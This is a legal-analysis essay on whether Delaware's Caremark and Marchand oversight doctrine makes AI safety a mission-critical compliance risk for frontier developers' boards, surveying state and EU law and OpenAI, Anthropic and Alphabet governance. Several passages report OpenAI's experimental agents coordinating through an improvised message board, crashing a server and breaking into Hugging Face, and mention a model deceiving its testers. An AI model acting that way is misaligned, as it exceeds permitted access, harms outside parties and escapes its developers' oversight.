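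The directors won because they had responded. McDonald's rewrote its harassment policy, hired outside experts, redesigned its training, opened a hotline for workers at franchise restaurants, and stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. The board eventually removed Fairhurst and the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, who had a relationship with a subordinate. Complaints continued, but Laster wrote that "[w]hether the response fixed the problem is not the test," according to Claims Journal's *Delaware Court Dismisses Shareholder Suit over McDonald’s Sexual Harassment Policies* (2023).

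### How Regions Bank's warnings added up

From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged customers overdraft fees on purchases they had enough money to cover when the bank approved them. Suppose a customer with $100 in her account spent $60 on groceries, and the bank approved the purchase. If a $70 bill was paid from the account before the grocery payment settled, only $30 remained, so the grocery payment overdrew the account and Regions charged a fee. In 2022, Regions paid $191 million to resolve the case with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), including about $141 million for customers.

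Federal law bans unfair and deceptive practices in consumer banking. Because Regions served retail customers, McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, found it "reasonably conceivable that overdraft practices were a central compliance risk". She never used the phrase "mission critical". The no-system claim failed quickly, since two board committees monitored the bank's compliance with federal rules and had discussed overdraft fees. That left the warnings, and most of them were weak:

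| Warning | Why it was not enough alone |
|---|---|
| Settlements by other banks and a 2016 regulators' webinar | No facts showed that the board had learned of them |
| Letters from senators | One predated the practice; the others asked many banks to drop fees during the pandemic |
| A 2019 CFPB order against another bank, USAA | It mainly concerned different violations |
| A July 2018 Federal Reserve bulletin on unfair overdraft fees | It covered this kind of fee but was hard to call a red flag "standing alone" |

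In November 2019 the audit committee received a draft complaint from Jeffrey Lee, a former senior lawyer at the bank. He said that he had told management the fees were illegal, that the bank had fired him for it, and that executives were delaying the change until they could replace the revenue. The USAA order had already led the board to discuss the Federal Reserve's bulletin explaining what the law prohibited, and Lee connected that prohibition to what Regions was doing.

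Yim and colleagues somewhat overstate how far McCormick went in combining weak warnings into a red flag. She called Lee's complaint the "most powerful red flag" and thought it could by itself have alerted the board that the fees were illegal. The other items mainly made it harder for the directors to dismiss Lee as a disgruntled former employee. Without his complaint, the weaker warnings were not enough to sustain a claim, and the claims against two directors who retired in April 2019, after the discussion of USAA but before the complaint, were dismissed.

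### When delay suggests bad faith

The Regions directors had not ignored Lee entirely. After he complained, the bank hired a law firm, Buckley, to review the fees. Two committees had resolved a month before his complaint to change the order in which the bank processed payments. In December 2019 the board heard that the changes would take another 14 to 18 months. The fees ended in July 2021, about 20 months after the complaint. The directors argued that they had only delayed, and that delay cannot amount to bad faith.

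McCormick rejected this because people often delay on purpose. The CFPB had found that Regions could have stopped the fees sooner but kept charging them for years while it looked for revenue to replace them. Lee had accused executives of the same thing. If the directors knew the fees were illegal and let them continue until the bank could replace the revenue, they were choosing to break the law for profit. Hiring Buckley was not enough to defeat the claim, because otherwise a board could defeat any claim by asking a lawyer to look into the problem. She distinguished the McDonald's case, where the company had changed course once its directors knew.

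The evidence of motive is weaker than it first appears. The CFPB's findings come from an order that Regions agreed to without a trial, and they describe the bank's conduct, not each director's intent. Regions also blacked out the substance of Buckley's advice. If Buckley said that the bank could not safely change its systems any faster, the directors would have a good defense. McCormick acknowledged that some of their arguments "might ultimately prevail". A month later she refused to certify an early appeal, according to Reynolds (2025).

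### Three ways to read "mission critical"

Lawyers have used these decisions to support different views of what the phrase does.

On one view, a risk must be mission critical to support a no-system claim. *Managing Caremark Risks*, in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, suggests that courts may be less willing to let such a claim proceed if the risk is not both "essential and mission critical" and externally regulated. It cites a 2021 ruling for FedEx's directors, in which illegal cigarette shipments were "an infinitesimal fraction" of the company's business and so not mission critical. Laster's Walmart opinion also sets a threshold, requiring a no-system claim to involve "a central compliance area that fiduciaries acting in good faith would monitor". For less important risks, he presumes that directors decide in good faith what to monitor.

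Another view is that a risk's importance is evidence of bad faith. Laster's sentence in the McDonald's case supports this most clearly. The law firm Weil (2023) emphasized that ignored-warnings claims need not concern mission-critical risks, and another firm, Goodwin (2023), told clients that oversight duties "extend beyond" such risks. Laster wrote only about what a court can infer, but *Clovis* supports a stronger version, in which the duty itself becomes stricter.

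The phrase "mission critical" may also add nothing to "central compliance risk". McCormick decided *Brewer* without using it, four weeks after she had warned in the Teligent case against confusing the two expressions. Halper and colleagues question whether a finding that a risk is mission critical affects the result at all, though they do not call the phrase redundant. Laster had not used the term in his January 2023 McDonald's opinion, and Glasscock had called it a "shibboleth" in the SolarWinds case.

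The results give them some support. Pipeline safety at NiSource, cybersecurity at SolarWinds and airplane safety at Boeing were all mission critical, yet the directors won in each case (at Boeing, in the 2026 ruling). Opioids at Walmart and overdraft fees at Regions mattered much less to those companies' survival, but the directors lost their motions to dismiss.

The decisions are best explained by treating a risk's importance as evidence of bad faith, though a no-system claim still needs a central compliance risk. In an ignored-warnings case, the shareholder can point to a warning the directors received, such as a memo or a complaint. In a no-system case there is usually no such document, so the judge has to infer bad faith largely from how obviously the board should have been monitoring the risk. An ice-cream maker's directors could hardly have forgotten about food safety, but Walmart's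 might in good faith never have thought about the rules for one of its many products. This is why Laster could call the difference between the kinds of claim "one of degree, not of kind".

A compliance risk can be central without threatening the company's existence, as the case of AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy had already suggested. It can also become central over time. Laster described a board with limited time that reasonably leaves a risk unmonitored until evidence builds up that the risk has "evolved into a core compliance risk". After that, the lack of a system to monitor it can support a claim. A company's public statements may speed this up. ACC Docket notes that the McDonald's court looked at the company's statements about respectful workplaces, and advises companies to check whether the risks they publicly call important are the ones their boards monitor.

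None of these decisions properly tests whether a risk must be mission critical, because the claims that survived in the Walmart and Regions cases depended on warnings. The decisions also differ on how much it matters that the activity at issue was a small part of the business. UPS had a settlement with New York over untaxed cigarettes, and its directors won in 2017 partly because the company made about 78,000 illegal shipments over several years while delivering more than 18 million packages a day. Laster distinguished that case by pointing to Walmart's strategy of drawing prescription customers to its stores. In his view, directors are less likely to have chosen to break the law for profit when the activity is a small share of the business, but other evidence can still show that they did.

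The cases conflict more deeply over how long directors may take to fix a problem. NiSource's board set a slow timetable for pipeline safety, and Boeing's board heard for years that retraining had not reduced false stamping. Judges accepted both boards' responses as good-faith efforts, although gas explosions and plane crashes are far worse than overdraft fees. If a risk's importance strongly affected the inference of bad faith, Regions's directors should have had more time than Boeing's. They had less because the bank was allegedly profiting from the violation and could have stopped charging the fees, while Boeing could not make its workers follow the rules just by deciding that they should.

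## Is AI safety a mission-critical compliance risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and their products can also hurt people. But food safety was heavily regulated as well as vital to Blue Bell's business, whereas American law barely addressed the safety of frontier models until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. There was still no final decision in June, according to Akerman lawyers in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*.

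### The suits that have come closest

On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and executives of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in federal court in California. According to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, the complaint alleges that the defendants let Google build its AI business on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages for the company and changes to how its board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so the California court would have to apply Delaware's law on directors' duties.

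Rosen accuses the board of ignoring red flags while a "tidal wave of litigation" built up, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Copyright is positive law, so he avoids the problem SolarWinds's shareholders had. His difficulty will be showing what the directors knew. In 2025 two federal judges in California held, on the facts before them, that training models on books was fair use, and directors who honestly relied on that view were not acting in bad faith. The allegation about pirated copies is more dangerous for the board, because one of those judges refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of them, and the company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

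An Apple shareholder filed a similar suit in August 2026, as Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports. Apple is incorporated in California, so a ruling in that suit would be less useful for interpreting *Marchand*.

Neither suit is about whether the models are safe. The closest Delaware case on that subject involves Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. In September 2026, its directors asked the Court of Chancery to dismiss a suit over child safety, arguing that the board had consistently monitored safety risks (Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*). An AI developer's directors would probably make the same argument.

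Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, also apply the doctrine to Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use. They ask whether its board looked into suspicions that a customer was diverting chips to China. Nvidia says its own review did not support those suspicions. The example fits the doctrine because export controls are binding law. But Sonnenfeld and Tian also write that directors must watch for risks that could ruin the company even if nobody could foresee them. That goes too far, because directors can't consciously ignore a danger they had no way to foresee.

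### One product or many

*Marchand* binds only the directors of Delaware corporations. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit but still owe the duty of oversight. Meta was a Delaware corporation as of 2025. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

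OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from people and businesses that use their models. If a court or regulator stopped them from running those models, they would have almost nothing to sell, like Blue Bell after it closed its plants. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud computing, so each of them could withdraw a dangerous model and stay in business.

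As the Walmart case suggests, that difference probably affects how easily a judge would infer bad faith more than it affects whether the duty exists. An Alphabet director could more plausibly say she had never thought about a particular rule on AI models than an Anthropic director could, but this gets harder to believe as AI makes up more of what Alphabet tells investors.

The comparison with Blue Bell is weak even for companies that sell only AI. Strine thought food safety was central because people will not buy ice cream they think might kill them, and Blue Bell lost its whole business for months. But an AI model can harm outsiders without putting off paying customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI said the incident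 did not affect its product or customer data. OpenAI kept selling its products after the break-in.

The threat to an AI developer would more likely come from courts, regulators and insurers. In its November 2026 share filing, Anthropic warned about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", as quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofit groups against five developers. Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such harm. Companies write these warnings broadly to protect themselves against later suits, so the passage does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But most of a company's directors have to sign a filing of this kind, so they could hardly tell a judge afterward that they had considered safety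 a side issue.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* offers the strongest support among commentators for treating AI risk as mission critical. It lists companies for which AI is "the very essence" of the business first among the likely cases. It also interprets the SolarWinds ruling as a sign that a risk can be mission critical even if no binding law covers it. Glasscock said this about cybersecurity but dismissed the suit. The essay suggests that AI might be the "extreme hypothetical" in which he could imagine liability for a business risk. A shareholder would do much better to find a law that the developer had broken than to rely on being that case.

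### Five risks and the law on each

"AI safety" covers dangers that the law treats very differently. The table lists the main American rules on each danger and what those rules leave for directors to decide.

| Risk | Main legal duties | What directors can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Consumer-protection and product-liability law | How cautious the product should be within those laws |
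| Misuse, such as help with a biological weapon | SB 53: assess the risk and apply the safeguards that the company has published | How dangerous a model must be before the safeguards apply |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | Computer-crime, unfair-competition and nuisance law, where courts hold the developer responsible | How much freedom to give agents |
| Loss of control of a model | SB 53: assess the risk, including from internal use, and report some incidents | Whether to build a more capable model |
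| Misuse of data and copyrighted works | Copyright, privacy and biometric laws | Which lawful data to use |

The law is clearest on data and copyright, which is probably why the first shareholder suits concern them. It is least settled on AI agents. Hacking statutes generally require that someone intentionally accessed a computer, and courts have barely begun to consider whose intent counts when an agent accesses one against its developer's wishes.

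California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, avoided that problem when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. The four nonprofits also rely on the unfair competition law. These general laws could supply the legal duty that an oversight claim needs, but a director may not recognize a violation, because the laws ban "unfair" conduct without specifying how a company should test a model, much as the rules in the Marriott case required "reasonable" security.

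### What California requires

SB 53 is more specific and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The statute covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

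A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including outside testing, the security of unreleased models, and the company's own use of its models. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

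Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury, even if the model is the company's best. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

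The statute requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Strine discounted the FDA's rules in *Marchand* because they were "not typically directed at the board", but this rule is. It doesn't ensure that directors hear about test results or incidents, since an employee has to decide to report them. But a director who got such a report could not later say that nobody had told her, and a company whose board never received one would have to show that no employee had complained or admit that it had broken the law.

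### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It also requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add rules, so New York's requirements may become more detailed without another vote in the legislature.

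The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, wherever they are incorporated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
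|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties on developers since August 2025; fines from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
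| Following a published framework | Required | Required | The Act requires risk mitigation; a voluntary code adds a written framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

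National Law Review reports New York's revenue threshold, and BillTrack50 lists the fines. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published on Public.Law, also lets the state charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

A Delaware judge could take the European rules into account. In the Marriott case, Vice Chancellor Will disregarded the British fine because of what the directors knew, not because the law was foreign.

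### The federal attempt to limit state laws

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could displace the state laws, and SB 53, under its own terms, gives way wherever federal law preempts it. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by June 2026, according to Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer who has argued for applying *Marchand* to AI.

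If Congress displaced these laws without replacing them, shareholders would lose their clearest examples of a legal duty. They would probably have to rely on copyright, fraud and consumer protection law, and on the European rules. Even uncertainty about whether federal law overrides these laws helps directors. Directors who honestly rely on a lawyer's advice that it has overridden part of SB 53 have not knowingly broken the law, even if a court later disagrees.

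Under California's statute, the state's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent incident-reporting rules, which a developer can choose to follow instead. If it does, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if that standard comes from guidance that is not otherwise binding.

### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

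SB 53 does something similar with a company's own promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that before it releases any new model, outside experts will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The experts need three more weeks, but a competitor is about to launch, so management releases the model without waiting for them to finish.

Before 2026, the company would have broken only a voluntary promise. A shareholder might have argued that it had misled the public, but missing the test would have looked much like failing to meet the card industry's security standards in the Marriott case, which were not law. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined up to $1 million, so missing the test now violates California law. If the directors knew about the missed test and approved the release anyway, they knowingly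 let the company break the law, which Delaware treats as disloyal.

*Clovis* is a useful precedent because the tumor-measuring standard in that case became a legal matter only once the company had adopted it for a regulated trial. An AI developer likewise chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the statute then requires the company to follow them.

The rule could even make voluntary standards enforceable. Meson describes the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as voluntary in name but mandatory in effect, because he expects judges to use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. That would help someone suing for negligence, but non-binding guidance did not help SolarWinds's shareholders. SB 53, however, requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards. If the developer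 writes that it will follow particular parts of the NIST framework, California can enforce those commitments.

The obvious weakness is that the company writes the rule. If it says only that it "aims to" or "may" test a model, nobody can show that it broke its promise. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so management could drop the outside test, release the model, and publish its reasons afterward. A careful lawyer might advise a developer to promise as little as the ten subjects allow, since the companies with the most demanding frameworks would face the most legal risk. Zurn saw a similar problem in treating Boeing's thorough board reports as evidence against its directors.

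The rule against lying is harder for companies to get around. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. For catastrophic risks from AI, Arlen's argument about misleading customers can therefore rely on a specific prohibition. A shareholder would still need evidence that the directors knew the published account was wrong, such as a board paper listing skipped tests in the same month that the company told the public it had done them all.

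### What remains business risk

Even with these statutes, American law does not prohibit a company from releasing a dangerous model. If the FDA finds that ice cream is adulterated, shipping it is a crime even if the maker followed its own manual. But a developer that honestly assesses a model, finds a serious risk, and applies the safeguards it promised before releasing it may have complied with SB 53, even if the safeguards later fail.

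Directors therefore keep wide discretion over the questions that people in the field argue about most: how fast to develop more capable models, how much computing power to devote to safety research, and whether to release a model when tests are inconclusive. Chandler's reasoning about hindsight in the Citigroup case applies well to these decisions, and to the ordinary risk that a model disappoints customers or a rival sells a better one.

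This reasoning is weaker when people outside the company bear most of the risk. Citigroup's shareholders stood to gain if subprime mortgages did well, so it made some sense to leave the decision to directors. People who never use a model don't share in the developer's profits or vote for its directors. But this is mainly an argument for a stricter safety statute. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, and judges are unlikely to turn it into a general duty to protect the public.

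For OpenAI and Anthropic, violating SB 53 is very probably a central compliance risk in Strine's sense. The statute regulates the one product their business depends on and addresses dangers that the companies themselves describe as catastrophic. A board that did not try to find out whether the company was following its framework would be exposed to a no-system claim. AI safety is a much broader subject than SB 53 compliance, and most of it remains outside the rule.

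### Thin statutes and small fines

Critics of applying *Marchand* can point out that the statutes demand little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "a foundational but limited regulatory regime" built around disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation. A judge might conclude that a duty to publish documents on time is just paperwork and cannot be central to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

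But the food-safety regulations that Strine cited in *Marchand* also consisted partly of written plans and hazard analysis. AI developers have no equivalent of the rest of food law, which includes inspectors and a ban on contaminated products. The comparison is good enough to show that a board should monitor compliance, but less helpful for showing that monitoring would have prevented a disaster.

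The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Bonta's suit asks for $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law, though courts can count many violations. If directors weighed only the fines against the cost of complying, they would often find it cheaper to pay.

Delaware law does not let directors treat fines as a cost of doing business, as the Massey Energy case shows. A fine can also be a small part of what a violation costs. Blue Bell's criminal penalties came to about 5% of the damage that Marchand's estate claims. For an AI developer, the larger costs would probably be lawsuits, lost contracts and restrictions on its models, but the European fine is also substantial and could be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

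Small fines may still weaken a claim in practice. Directors can more easily say that they honestly regarded a rule as minor when the regulator has little power to enforce it, and a shareholder will have trouble recovering much if the only loss she can trace to the violation is a $1 million penalty.

### A remedy for the wrong loss

The most serious objection is that a derivative suit recovers only what the developer lost, even if its model helped someone attack a hospital network and patients suffered. If an attack by runaway agents cost other businesses $2 billion and the developer $20 million in penalties and legal fees, a shareholder could seek only the $20 million from the directors. SB 53, by contrast, counts deaths, injuries and damaged property as harm, and expressly excludes any fall in the value of shares.

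The suit would be useless in the worst cases. The nonprofits' complaint mentions possible human extinction, which would leave no one alive to bring a suit. Less extreme disasters could bankrupt the developer and cause losses many times larger than its directors' insurance coverage.

Defenders of the duty can answer that it is meant to prevent harm by giving directors a personal reason to ask questions. It can also work after a smaller incident. The 2022 Boeing settlement brought new safety reporting as well as a payment from insurers, and an incident can give shareholders grounds to inspect board minutes that the public never sees. Bonta's suit might eventually create a similar opportunity at OpenAI, if it leads to penalties or restrictions whose cost the company could try to recover from its directors. The duty does deter directors, but only modestly, because they rarely pay from their own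 pockets and because liability capped at the company's loss gives them less reason to worry about harm to others than about harm to the business.

The claim would also be hard to prove. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems often work as "black boxes", which makes it harder to monitor them and to find out what went wrong. Under Zurn's 2026 Boeing ruling, a warning has to point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. A report that a model had deceived its testers in one experiment might be too loosely connected to a break-in by different agents six months later, even if engineers suspected the same cause.

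### Boards that already discuss safety

Directors of frontier developers also have a defense that Blue Bell's directors lacked, because safety is a constant subject at their companies. A few board meetings on it would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system at all. SolarWinds's directors won their case with oversight that consisted of two committees and one briefing.

That defense would be weaker if the reports gave directors little information. A committee that heard only that tests had gone well might not meet the standard McCormick applied in the Teligent case. Developers also increasingly use AI to watch other AI, so the board's information can depend on a monitoring system that fails without anyone noticing. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the bad-faith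 standard unchanged but creates a new type of red flag, which is evidence that the monitoring itself has stopped working. Examples might include a sharp fall in alerts or an outsider's complaint about something the system should have caught.

This seems right, and it applies especially to OpenAI, which, according to Bonta's complaint, learned about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. If directors hear that a victim detected the company's agents before the company did, they have received a warning about its monitoring, whatever they heard at earlier meetings. They could satisfy the duty by demanding an explanation and following up on the repairs. If they accepted a general assurance and another outsider reported a similar incident a few months later, a shareholder would have the beginnings of an ignored-warnings claim.

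## What the boards of frontier AI companies are told about safety

Outsiders can check an AI company for about half of the six facts that decided *Marchand*. Published frameworks and governance agreements may show whether the board has a safety committee, whether management must report to it, and whether the directors discuss safety on a schedule. But they can't show whether managers kept failed tests from the directors or passed on only the good results. Marchand needed Blue Bell's minutes to find that out. OpenAI has published the most about its board's role in safety, Anthropic somewhat less, and Google DeepMind very little.

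### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025).

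The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticizes the restructuring. The committee can now require safeguards, up to halting a release. In decisions about safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

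At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said management had not pushed back. This is good evidence for the directors if a judge looks for signs of effective oversight, as McCormick did in the Teligent case. SolarWinds's directors won with much less evidence.

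The weak point is timing. The published descriptions tie the committee's briefings to releases and set no regular schedule, but OpenAI's worst known incident in 2026 came from models it was still testing. Not For Private Gain has put together the events that led to the July attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's disclosures:

- In May, a team noticed that agents in separate test environments were using an improvised message board to communicate.
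- On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the evaluations after patching the server.

None of these events involved a release, so none would have triggered a release briefing. The coalition does not know whether the committee heard about any of them before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that began afterward. If management told the directors nothing in May or June, the situation would match one of Strine's six facts, that managers received "red, or at least yellow, flags" without passing them on to the board. That alone would probably not support a no-system claim against a board whose committee had twice asked for a delay.

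### A committee on the other board

A shareholder suing on OpenAI Group's behalf would accuse its directors, but the safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the company.

The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Neither has a vote on OpenAI Group's board. The news agency UNB reported that Kolter can attend that board's meetings and see all its safety information, and the OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as a non-voting observer.

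A judge would probably credit OpenAI Group's directors with the committee's work. Strine was willing to treat the Blue Bell companies as one enterprise, and most of OpenAI Group's directors belong to the board that the committee serves. But the arrangement could make it harder for a shareholder to find the facts, because under Section 220 she would get OpenAI Group's minutes and probably not those of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. If OpenAI Group's minutes contained little about safety because the committee handled it, she could truthfully allege that the board rarely discussed the subject. The directors would then have to produce the Foundation's records to defend themselves.

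The committee also depends heavily on what management tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Blue Bell's outside directors depended on Bridges in much the same way.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, gives the committee strong powers to review management's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is narrower. It matters more in court because OpenAI has designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires, and California can fine the company for breaking it. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

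The newer framework gives the committee one task, reviewing material updates to the framework itself. It refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks under European rules, but does not describe a similar role for OpenAI Group's board.

The document describes how staff should detect an incident, judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". It commits the company to reporting to the authorities within "the required deadlines", but does not say that anyone must tell the directors. OpenAI's separate internal response plan may require this, but a shareholder could not rely on that plan without seeing it.

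If OpenAI's management released a model without briefing the committee, it would depart from the company's stated practice and perhaps from its agreements with the attorneys general. It is much less clear that this would violate SB 53, because the briefing appears in the framework that OpenAI did not designate.

After Boeing's 2022 settlement, management had to tell the company's safety committee about significant incidents within 24 hours where practicable. OpenAI could add a similar one-sentence rule to close the gap in incident reporting.

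### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored a version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that did not name a board committee for safety. That version relied on a Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. Both went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving decisions to train or release models. The board received the reports and approved changes to the policy.

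The board therefore had a right to information but no stated role in approving each release. But a Delaware board can overrule its chief executive whether or not a safety policy says so, and directors who had read an unfavorable Safeguards Report could not claim they lacked the power to act on it.

Anthropic also sends its reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. Under the same version of the policy, the company consulted the Trust on changes to it. Before going ahead with a deployment, the company also sent the Trust its decision and the Safeguards Report supporting it. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's plan to go public, the Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock.

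Informing the trustees would not fulfill the directors' own duty, because an oversight claim concerns what the board tried to find out. But the directors have another reason to read the reports, because the trustees, who choose most of the directors, have them too.

The policy did better than OpenAI's on timing. It set evaluations at fixed intervals as well as after large increases in computing power, which should produce reports even when no release is coming. It also let staff report violations of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the report concerned that officer's own conduct. The policy did not require other complaints to reach the board, though SB 53 now requires large developers to share employees' reports with directors every quarter.

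By the standard in *Marchand*, the missing committee is a small problem, because Anthropic's policy required management to send the board its two main safety reports, whereas Blue Bell's managers had no such obligation.

### Google DeepMind and Alphabet's directors

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's directors would be the defendants in an oversight suit. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention Alphabet's board. It referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates, without identifying them or explaining whether they can make decisions or only give advice.

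Under the framework, the company aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety. The framework had no comparable provision for telling Alphabet's board.

Alphabet's directors may still hear a lot about AI safety. A listed company has many ways of reporting risk to its board that a document about testing models would not mention, and Alphabet could answer a lawsuit by producing board minutes. But this framework contains no public rule guaranteeing that directors will hear bad news. Alphabet also has so many other businesses to discuss that its directors could go a long time without noticing that nobody had raised AI safety.

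### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That paper defines the board's function as overseeing senior managers' decisions about risk, and calls for an audit function independent enough to challenge those decisions.

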